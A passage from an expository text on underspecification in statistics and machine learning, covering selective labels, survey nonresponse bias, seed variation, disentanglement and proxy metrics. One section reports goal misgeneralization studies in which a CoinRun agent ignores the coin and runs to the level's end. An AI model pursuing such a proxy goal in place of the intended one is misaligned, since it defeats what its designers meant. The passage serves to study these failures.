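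*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) used this comparison to study bail in New York City. In its policy simulation, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The comparison between judges isn't enough to produce these figures, because the algorithm would release some defendants whom judges had detained. The researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those detained defendants would have behaved. If judges noticed something in court that the files omit, the detained defendants may have been riskier than they looked on paper. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used natural variation in bail decisions to address the fact that outcomes are observed only for released defendants, and found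 that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. So what judges notice in court doesn't seem to help most of them much, at least when they disagree with an algorithm.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025), D'Amour recalls meeting the same problem while consulting for a small-loans company. It was easy to check the model when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers approved, because the company had the repayment records, but there were no such records for loans that the model would have approved and the officers refused. He uses the example to explain two results by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

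One result concerns a randomised trial in which some loan officers see an algorithm's advice and others don't. Count one unit of cost for each loan that ends in default and ℓ units for each rejected applicant who would have repaid. Nobody can count the second kind of mistake directly. But the share of applicants who would repay is the same in both arms of the trial, because the lender assigned them at random, so it cancels when we subtract one arm's cost from the other's:

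difference in cost = (1 + ℓ) × difference in share who got a loan and defaulted − ℓ × difference in share approved.

Suppose officers approve 65% of applicants with advice and 60% without it, and the share of all applicants who are approved and then default is 7% with advice and 6% without it. With ℓ = 1, the difference is 2 × 1 − 5 = −3. The advice reduces mistakes by three per 100 applicants, even though no one knows which rejected applicants would have repaid.

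The other result concerns an algorithm that would decide alone and is not yet in use. Its performance relative to the officers is only partly identified. When it is compared with one group of officers, the range of possible differences has a width of (1 + ℓ) times the share of applicants whom the algorithm would approve and the officers rejected. If that share is 15% and ℓ = 1, the range is 30 points wide. At one end, all 15 of every 100 applicants would default, and the algorithm makes 15 mistakes that the officers avoided; at the other, all 15 would repay, and it avoids 15 mistakes that the officers made. Data from two groups of officers can narrow the range, since each group's loans reveal some outcomes that the other's don't.

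A lender can also collect the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it receives 100,000 applications and would normally reject 40,000, approving one in twenty of those would produce 2,000 loans, enough to estimate the default rate among rejected applicants to within about two percentage points. A court would find it much harder to justify randomly releasing defendants it would normally detain.

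### Why a very large survey can be badly wrong

Surveys have the same problem, because people choose whether to respond. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the resulting error in 2018. Let R be 1 for people who respond and 0 for others, f the share who respond, Y the answer of interest, σ its standard deviation in the population, and ρ the correlation between R and Y. The average among respondents differs from the population average by the covariance of R and Y divided by f. That covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, so

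error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

If f is small, the middle factor is large, and a tiny correlation can cause a large error.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) applies the formula to surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Delphi-Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000, while a survey by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000. The paper compares the estimates for May 2021 with vaccination counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The last two columns below are calculated from Meng's formula with 255 million adults and σ = 0.5, which is about right when close to half the population is vaccinated. They are approximate because the surveys also weighted their responses.

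| Survey | Responses | Overestimate | Implied ρ | Size of a random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | 17 points | 0.011 | 9 |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points | 0.005 | 13 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | 4.2 points | 0.0002 | 140 |

For Delphi-Facebook, f is about 0.001 and the middle factor is 32, so a correlation of 0.011 is enough to produce a 17-point error (0.011 × 32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17). Bradley and colleagues put the effective sample size below 10. The standard margin of error for 250,000 random responses would be 0.2 points, far smaller than the survey's actual error. The CDC's counts also contain errors, but even if they were off by 5%, the overestimate would still be between 14 and 20 points.

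More responses would fix this if ρ stayed the same, because the middle factor in the formula falls as f rises, but ρ usually changes too. Suppose half of adults are vaccinated and vaccinated people are twice as likely to respond. Two thirds of respondents will then be vaccinated whether there are a thousand of them or ten million, and ρ grows just fast enough to cancel the fall in the middle factor. The responses would look the same if two thirds of adults were vaccinated and everyone was equally likely to respond. With 99.9% of answers missing, worst-case bounds on the vaccination rate run from about 0.07% to 99.97%, which is too wide to help.

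There is also no standard correction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys of COVID-19 vaccination among people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. The error was statistically significant in 29 of them, and 24 of those were overestimates. But seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 were underestimates. A correction based on the early surveys would have adjusted the later ones in the wrong direction.

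Comparisons within a survey can be more reliable than its totals. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* extends Meng's formula to the difference between two averages. If a survey overstates vaccine uptake by 15 points among men and 13 among women, its estimate of the gap between them is off by only two points.

### When the held-out test is itself invalid

A model's error rate is also an average, so selection can distort it. Developers usually estimate it by training the model on part of their data and counting its mistakes on the rest. This works for any model if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the developers care about. With 10,000 such test cases, the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

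Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, studies what happens when nobody controls which cases enter the data. For example, a film site records ratings of films that people chose to watch, often because the site recommended them. A few films have thousands of ratings, and most have very few. The site may want to know how well its model predicts every user's opinion of every film, including user-film pairs it will probably never observe.

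Nickel's definition of test validity starts from a possible world f, a complete table of answers that agrees with the data and the assumptions. Let L(f, h) be the average error of a model h in that world, over all the cases of interest, and let θ be any estimate of that error from the data. The setting is test-valid, to within ε and with confidence 1 − δ, if at least one model satisfies

P(|θ − L(f, h)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

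where f is drawn at random from the possible worlds. One model is enough to meet this condition, so a setting that fails it is in serious trouble.

The main assumption is that the table of ratings has rank k, meaning that k numbers per user and k per film account for every rating. Suppose k = 2, and a rating is the user's taste for action times the film's action score plus the user's taste for romance times its romance score. A user has rated only one film, which scores 1 on both, and gave it a 4. Their two tastes add to 4, but the data don't show how the 4 divides between them, so their opinion of a pure romance could be almost anything. To determine k tastes, we need at least k ratings from each user, and by the same argument at least k for each film.

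Nickel proves that if any user or film has fewer than k ratings, the probability in the definition is zero for every model, every ε and every estimate, including estimates that reweight the data to correct for selection. The paper's main theorem then limits how many users or films can have at least k ratings when ratings follow a power law, meaning that the share with more than k ratings falls roughly as k to the power −α. With values of α and the minimum count that match a dataset of book ratings, all users have enough ratings for rank 8, but at most 58.8% do for rank 10, at most 11.3% for rank 20 and at most 0.2% for rank 100.

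The zero probability depends on an assumption that is easy to reject. Nickel treats all possible worlds as equally likely and lets the ratings in them grow without limit, so almost every world is very far from any prediction. Real ratings run from one to five stars, so if one user in a million has too few ratings, errors about that user can change the average by at most a few millionths of a star. The number of users with too few ratings is more informative than the zero probability because it indicates how much of the table is in doubt.

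Nickel's argument also gives all worlds equal weight, which someone with good reason to think that most people's tastes are similar would not do. It counts every user–film pair equally, but a site that only wants to predict ratings of films people will actually choose doesn't need that, and its ordinary test may be fine. Nickel assumes that ratings contain no noise and that their counts follow a power law, though noise would make matters worse and any heavily uneven distribution has a similar effect. Nickel also applies the argument to question answering by language models, treating facts as triples of subject, relation and object, but the proof extends to triples only if the relations add no complexity.

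The experiment used MovieLens 100k, a dataset of 100,000 film ratings. Nickel constructed 100 tables of approximately rank 50 that all matched the recorded ratings almost exactly but differed as much as possible elsewhere. For a typical pair of tables, the median difference between unrecorded ratings was 23% to 49% of the scale, or roughly one to two stars. For half of the unrecorded ratings, the largest disagreement among the 100 tables exceeded 77% of the scale. Nickel kept ratings within their normal limits, so the objection about infinite ratings does not apply.

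However, it doesn't isolate the effect of passive collection. The dataset has 943 users and 1,682 films, so a table of rank 50 has 128,750 free parameters, more than the 100,000 ratings available to determine them. The table would have been undetermined even if the ratings had been spread evenly. Nickel also reports that at rank 60 the requirement holds for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers, which is one of the seven homemakers in the dataset.

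More data of the same kind would help far more than Nickel suggests for items that already appear in the data, though it would not help for items that the system never shows to anyone. Nickel calculates that with 10 million items, it would take 2 × 10²¹ further observations on average to see a given item once, but this seems to be a mistake. The calculation takes the formula for how many items have a given number of ratings and uses it as each item's chance of receiving the next one. Under the power law in Nickel's own example, every item already has at least five ratings, and the average wait for another is about 12 million observations.

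A site that only needs to measure its model's average error could do so more cheaply by paying people to watch and rate 10,000 randomly chosen films. Hoeffding's inequality would then apply again. The ratings wouldn't improve the model's predictions for obscure films, but they would show how inaccurate those predictions are.

### Laboratory tests that somebody had to order

Doctors decide which outcomes and measurements are recorded in hospital data. A patient has a lactate result only if someone suspected a problem and ordered the test. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) ask whether any analysis of such records can separate a patient's physiology from the care process that determined what was measured.

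To divide a test's predictive power between its result and the decision to order it, researchers using one hospital's records would need to know how results would be distributed among patients who never had the test. Those results are unobserved, like the outcomes of the lender's rejected applicants. In one small example, two explanations of identical records gave different values, 0.247 and 0.556 bits, for the information that the result and the decision together carry about the outcome. Databases often enter a code such as −1 for "no test", so the results column also records whether anyone ordered the test. A model can then appear to be learning from lactate when it is learning from the suspicions that led doctors to order the test.

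Researchers might instead compare hospitals, assuming that medical practice differs between them but biology doesn't. Shahin and colleagues give an example with invented numbers, in which an algorithm flags patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. These are the records per 100 patients.

| | Flagged, died | Flagged, survived | Not flagged, died | Not flagged, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
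| Hospital 0 | 23 | 11 | 15 | 51 |
| Hospital 1 | 51 | 15 | 11 | 23 |

Among flagged patients, 67.6% died at hospital 0 and 77.3% at hospital 1, a gap of 9.6 points. Two explanations reproduce the table exactly.

| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Share with sepsis, hospitals 0 and 1 | 30%, 70% | 34%, 66% |
| Error rate of the flag | 10% | 0% |
| Deaths among patients with sepsis | 80%, 80% | 67.6%, 77.3% |
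| Deaths among patients without sepsis | 20%, 20% | 22.7%, 32.4% |
| Effect of moving a patient with sepsis from hospital 0 to 1 | None | 9.6 points more likely to die |

If the explanation is that the hospitals have different patients, a flagged patient at hospital 0 is more likely to be a false alarm because sepsis is rarer there. About 340 flagged patients from each hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap, but no number of patients would show which explanation is right. Shahin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises for almost any imperfect summary of the record when hospitals have different patients. Finding no gap wouldn't rule out differences in care either, since they could cancel out within each group.

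They prove that a gap would be impossible if three assumptions all held: biological invariance, exclusion and sufficiency. A gap therefore shows that at least one is false, but not which one. They also list what can be learned from observational records about each of their assumptions. The "summary" is whatever a model computes from the record, such as the flag.

| Assumption | Meaning | Can the records check it? |
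|---|---|---|
| Positivity | Every kind of patient has some chance of getting the test and some chance of not getting it | Partly |
| Domain restriction | No result exists unless someone did the test | True by definition |
| Biological invariance | Patients in the same physiological state face the same risk at every hospital | No |
| Different case mix | Hospitals have different kinds of patients | Yes, if the summary varies between hospitals and works the same way in each |
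| Exclusion | Given physiology and hospital, neither the ordering of the test nor the summary is related to the outcome | No |
| Sufficiency | Patients with the same summary have the same mix of physiological states at every hospital | No |
| Lossy summary | The summary doesn't fully determine physiology | No, but it is nearly always true |

Exclusion is doubtful whenever a test result leads to treatment, and guiding treatment is the usual reason for ordering a test. Shahin and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the form of the problem.

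The proof allows any explanation that fits the records, including the one in which the flag is never wrong. A validation study could rule out an error-free flag. If it found that the flag errs 10% of the time at both hospitals, the death rates for patients with and without sepsis would be 80% and 20% at each, and the explanation with different patients would be correct. Without such a study, researchers can still calculate the minimum error rate needed to explain the gap between the hospitals if biology is the same at both. An error rate of 2% could produce a gap of at most 2.9 points and a rate of 5% at most 7.5 points, so the observed gap of 9.6 points requires an error rate of at least about 6.3%.

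Tests that every patient receives can also help. If a hospital gives everyone two tests for sepsis, the results divide patients into four groups, which gives three independent proportions. Two hospitals give six, and there are six unknowns: the share of patients with sepsis at each hospital, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Shahin and colleagues prove that this is enough to find all six, and then each hospital's death rates, if the hospitals have different shares of patients with sepsis and both tests do better than chance. Each test must also be equally accurate at both hospitals, and its errors must be unrelated to the other test's errors and to whether the patient dies. If both tests tend to miss the same early cases, the calculation will be wrong. But laboratories can study when their tests fail, which is easier than using records to find out whether two hospitals treat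 identical patients differently.

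## How training chooses among models that fit equally well

Two explanations fit the sepsis records perfectly, but a hospital that trains a model on those records gets only one model, so something other than the data must determine which explanation it learns. The architecture makes some functions easier to represent than others. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error, reaches some solutions more readily than others. The random seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training data. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of several hypotheses that fit equally well.

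### How gradient descent breaks a tie

Suppose again that two variables in a dataset, x1 and x2, are always equal, and that the outcome is always twice their value. A linear model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, so it fits perfectly whenever w1 + w2 = 2. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Since x1 and x2 are equal, both weights change by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes.

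| Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.5 and 2.5 | −0.5 |

The three models make the same prediction for every record the source can produce. If the seed sets the starting weights, it also determines the prediction for a case where x1 and x2 differ. An architecture that uses only x1 would predict 2, whatever the seed. A small penalty on the squares of the weights would bring the weights close to 1 and 1 from any starting point, which would make the prediction stable but no better supported by the data.

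*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from epidemic forecasting. A standard model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and little else can be estimated from early case counts. The rate is 0.1 a day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5% in the second. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D at which gradient descent started. Data on how long patients remain infectious would show which values are right.

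Greater capacity can enlarge the set of tied models. A more flexible model can behave in more ways where there are no data, as McCormick's smooth-bump proof showed. A model with more parameters than records can also fit those records exactly in many ways. D'Amour and colleagues analysed very large networks with a random first layer and a trained second layer. Networks with different first layers had indistinguishable errors on new data from the same source. But a small shift in the inputs, chosen to raise one network's error, roughly tripled that error and barely affected the other networks. More records can remove ties that exist only because there are too few records, but if x1 = x2 in every record, no number of records will separate w1 from w2.

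### Retraining the same model with different seeds

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Underspecification is looser than observational equivalence because the models need not be exactly tied. It matters when the models behave differently on data from elsewhere.

The researchers looked for such differences by retraining models while changing little more than the random seed, and checked that their ordinary test scores nearly matched. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. If the retrained models differ on a stress test, the data and training procedure did not determine that behaviour.

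One case used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
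| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much in accuracy on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their scores on ordinary images gave little indication of which would do better on pixelated ones. However, average accuracy also fell by 56 points, and most of that drop occurred in every copy, so an unlucky random seed explains at most a few points of it.

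The other case used the language model BERT. The researchers pretrained it five times, then trained each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. The stress test compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two similarity scores indicates whether a model associates the profession more with women or with men.

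Across professions, the correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in the job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds. Models with stronger gender associations were barely more accurate, if at all. A developer could therefore have picked a model with weaker associations and lost little accuracy, but the ordinary test would not have shown which model to pick.

### What changes as models grow

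BiT is larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on far more images, but its copies were not consistently more alike than ResNet-50's. They varied less on pixelated images and more on images with altered contrast. The comparison probably understates BiT's variation, because all its copies shared the same pretraining and differed only in the final stage of training.

Later studies of language models found more stability. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training generally followed a very similar course across seeds, with a few outlying runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models trained from different seeds. The models first became more alike and then diverged sharply.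 Larger models grew more alike again later in training, but smaller ones never did. Models agreed more on common words and function words than on rare words and content words.

Even at 3 billion parameters, whether an effect is stable across training seeds depends on what is measured. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports the effect of adding an early stage of training on artificial data. In each category of practical task, the effect had the same direction across all three seeds, but on a grammar test it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

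Scale may therefore make the seed less important, at least for predictions that the training data test directly. But models can also agree because they all choose the same option among several that fit equally well. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had coding models write ten programs for each of several incomplete task descriptions. On one set of tasks, all ten programs behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of cases, depending on the model. The programs followed a single reading of the task, often not the intended one, so their agreement hid the fact that the description was incomplete. The experiment compared repeated answers from the same model, not answers from retrained models, but agreement between seeds can mislead in the same way.

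A developer can search more deliberately for models that fit equally well. The method in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains a set of models that must all fit the data but rely on different features. If it succeeds, it produces several working models that ordinary retraining might never have found and that make different predictions in new situations.

### The agent that ran past the coin

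In the video game CoinRun, a player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent and rewarded it only for getting the coin, which was always at the right end. Getting the coin and going to the right therefore earned the same reward in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and went to the end of the level.

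The agent still avoided obstacles, so it had kept its skills but applied them to the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a similar check in maze games. Agents that failed when the intended goal and a proxy required different behaviour still did well when both required the same behaviour. They also scored well on the proxy, which was never used as a reward.

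Unlike the gender associations in BERT, the failure in CoinRun was consistent across seeds, so retraining would not have revealed that other models fit equally well. The agent might have learned to go right, or to head for the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "go right". But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so the same rewards had led two parts of the system to different proxies.

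In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not distinguish colour from shape, so the preference came from the agent's inductive bias.

Success rates can hide this kind of failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent in *CoinRun* still got 59.1% of randomly placed coins. But an agent that chose at random among moves to the right got 55.5%, so most of the successes were accidental.

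Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin if just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Armstrong's standard agent missed about 41% of such coins, so in that mixture it would lose only about 0.8% of the available reward. Training can act on even that small difference in reward, but it can't when there is no difference at all.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. An agent that pursued coins only in the last fifth would have received as much reward in training, so in this case the inductive bias favoured the intended goal.

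Armstrong and colleagues instead asked a person to choose between reward functions that fit equally well. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical image for each and choose the right one. The person was needed because the unrewarded levels could show that the candidates differed, but not which one the designers meant. After that choice and further training, the agent got 71.7% of the coins, compared with 65.4% for a version that pursued the average of the two rewards without asking anyone. The company was testing its own method on a single game, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases where nobody knows what the candidates should be.

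### Networks that agree without evidence

McCormick's pea-plant simulation shows that agreement between models can be misleading. Networks trained on the hybrid cross had to predict the results of a cross with a wrinkled-green plant. The parents of all 6,000 training offspring looked the same, so the data contained no information about the effect of changing the parents' appearance. The networks' predictions depended on their architecture and training.

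The table shows how much the networks disagree, again measured as the total distance between a network's four predicted probabilities and the group's average. "Near-optimal" runs had a held-out loss within 0.01 of the best.

| Training data | All 60 runs | Near-optimal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid cross only | 0.189 | 0.095 |
| Several crosses, with the type of cross recorded | 0.095 | 0.029 |

Picking the runs with the best scores halved the disagreement. Recording the type of cross and adding more crosses also halved it, but the design does not separate the effects of these two changes. All three together cut the disagreement by about 85%.

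Even 0.095 is small compared with the 0.625 that separates the predictions of Mendel's rule from those of the rule without inheritance on the same measure. A group of networks split evenly between the two rules would score about 0.31. The near-optimal networks' predictions were therefore much closer to one another than the two rules' predictions are, on a question that could not be answered from their data.

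### Separating hidden factors

A similar problem arises when a model has to discover what varies in a set of images. Suppose the images show discs whose size, s, and brightness, b, vary independently, each measured on a scale where it follows a standard bell curve. A disentangled representation would have one number for size and another for brightness. But the mixtures u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and s and b can be recovered from them. A program that draws discs from u and v can therefore produce the same images, equally often, as one that draws them from s and b.

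Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version. Let z be any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z:

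∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

A representation that separates the factors in z must mix the factors in f(z), and we can't tell from the images which set is the true one. The factors don't have to follow bell curves. If they were uniformly distributed, we could convert each to a bell curve, mix them as above, and convert them back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the result holds even with infinite data, which is enough for simple supervised methods to find the right answer.

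The theorem places no limits on how images are generated, but real images might have structure that favours the true factors. To see what happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets whose true factors were known. They used six methods, each with six strengths of the penalty meant to encourage separation, and 50 seeds for each combination. The method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

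Some runs separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. When they took the settings that scored best on one dataset and used them on another, those settings did at least as well as a random choice on the same measure of separation only 59.3% of the time. This rose to 80.7% when they reused the settings on the original dataset with a new seed, but that required labels for the true factors.

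Locatello and colleagues suggest using information about which images belong together, the order of images in time, or interaction with the objects. Suppose we know that each pair of images shows a disc of the same size at two brightnesses. Within a pair, s stays fixed while u and v both change, so a representation with one number that never changes within a pair has isolated size. An agent that can dim the light can create such pairs itself. Restrictions on how the factors combine can also help. If the data are linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian factors, we can recover the factors, much as LiNGAM used the shape of the noise to find the direction of cause.

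### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

We can predict a planet's orbit in at least two ways. Kepler's method is to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue along the curve. Newton's is to calculate the sun's pull and how it changes the planet's motion. For a single planet orbiting a sun, both methods give the same positions, but only Newton's extends directly to a planet that a passing star has disturbed.

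In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of simulated orbits. Its predictions of new positions had an R-squared above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that summarised its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance.

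A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law, but it had an important advantage. The orbit of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's mass, while the force on it is proportional to that mass. Positions alone therefore leave the size of the force poorly determined. This can't explain the whole failure, though, because a learner that used Newton's method could still have found how the force changes with distance. Acceleration can be calculated from three successive positions, Δt apart:

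acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt².

Rounding made this calculation difficult. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins across 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), so each bin was 0.014 units wide. For weekly positions of the Earth, the quantity in brackets is about 0.0145 units, or roughly one bin, so a model would have to combine many positions to estimate the force.

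Vafa and colleagues also found that architecture affected what models learned in a much simpler task. The models saw sequences of moves along a line with five positions, and every architecture learned to predict only legal moves. The researchers then trained the models on small sets of random labels for the positions and checked whether they gave the same label to sequences that ended in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48, while an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step, scored 0.78.

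In the board game Othello, models trained to predict moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly but got the set of legal next moves right. Training rewarded only the predictions, and different boards can allow the same legal moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the planetary experiment so that a transformer did learn forces. They used one planet, a sun of fixed strength and exact coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied the context length, the number of past positions the model could use. Newton's method needs only two:

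next ≈ 2 × current − previous − GM·Δt² × current / r³,

where the positions are measured from the sun and GM is the strength of its pull. The researchers tested how accurately a linear formula could read forces and ellipse measurements from the network's internal activity. These are the approximate R-squared values.

| Context length | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
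| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Short contexts thus favoured Newton's description, while longer contexts favoured Kepler's and gave more accurate predictions. A developer who chose the best predictor would therefore have rejected the Newtonian model. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two positions. This choice gave the model much less help than the law of gravity would have, but it still relied on knowledge of physics that the prediction scores did not provide.

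The readings don't prove that the network calculates the next position from the force. With a sun of known strength and a fixed time step, two positions normally determine the ellipse as well, so the network could be using that instead. A stronger test would change the force represented inside the network and check whether the predicted path bends accordingly.

### Simplicity as evidence and as an assumption

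When two explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simpler one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, justify treating simplicity as evidence by drawing on the theory of algorithms, in which simpler programs that could have produced a process are more likely to have done so. They also think the success of deep learning suggests that the world contains this kind of structure, in which case a learner that favours simple explanations will tend to be right.

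McCormick replies that simplicity is "itself an identifying assumption", since it selects one of several explanations that the data can't distinguish. McCormick accepts that relying on simplicity often works, but asks researchers to state how they measure it, which alternatives remain, and what result would count against their choice.

Bayesian inference shows why both answers are attractive. Let U and V be two regions of a neural network's possible parameter settings, each surrounding a different solution. Write ℓ for a solution's average loss per record and λ for its complexity, which in an ordinary statistical model is half the number of parameters. From the results that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, the log odds of U over V after n records are approximately

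n(ℓ_V − ℓ_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) log n.

Suppose V fits better than U by 0.001 per record, but its λ is higher by 10. With 10,000 records, the expression is about +82, which strongly favours U, the simpler but less accurate solution. With a million records, it is about −862, which strongly favours V. More data of the same kind therefore correct a preference for the simpler solution when that solution fits worse.

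In an exact tie, the first term is zero, and the odds favour U more strongly as the data accumulate. In the infection survey, no amount of data changed the odds between A and B because each was a single hypothesis, whereas U and V are regions. A simpler solution has more settings around it that fit almost as well, so its region loses probability more slowly as the data rule out poor fits. Both solutions give the data the same distribution, so the odds shift in the same way whichever is true. The growing confidence in U therefore comes from the shape of the model and the prior, and is not evidence that U gives the right answer to a question on which the two solutions differ. Networks trained by gradient descent need not follow these odds exactly, though researchers have found the theory a useful guide to how they develop.

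When two models fit the data equally well, evidence for the simpler one therefore has to come from outside the data. If simple rules have usually held up in later experiments in a particular field, that record is a good reason to prefer them in that field and a weaker reason elsewhere. A simpler rule can still be false. For example, the rule that gives every pea plant fixed chances of each trait, whatever its parents, is simpler than Mendel's rule and fits the hybrid cross just as well, but it is false. The measure of simplicity also matters. "Get the coin" is a simple instruction to a person, but "go right" was apparently easier for the CoinRun agent to learn.

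## What optimisation does to a proxy metric

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Often, though, developers can't record the target, so they train a model to predict or maximise a proxy metric instead. The proxy may be wrong even before it is optimised, and optimising it can increase the error.

### Health costs in place of health needs

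Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a risk score above the 97th percentile. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year instead of their need for care, which insurance claims don't record.

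The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers suggest that Black patients cost less because they had more trouble getting care, trusted doctors less, or received different treatment. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

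Nobody was manipulating costs to change the scores. More claims data would not have closed the gap either, because low spending can mean that a patient is healthy or that an ill patient gets little care. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". They could see the problem because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results from the hospital's own records.

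They then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different quantity, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
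| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

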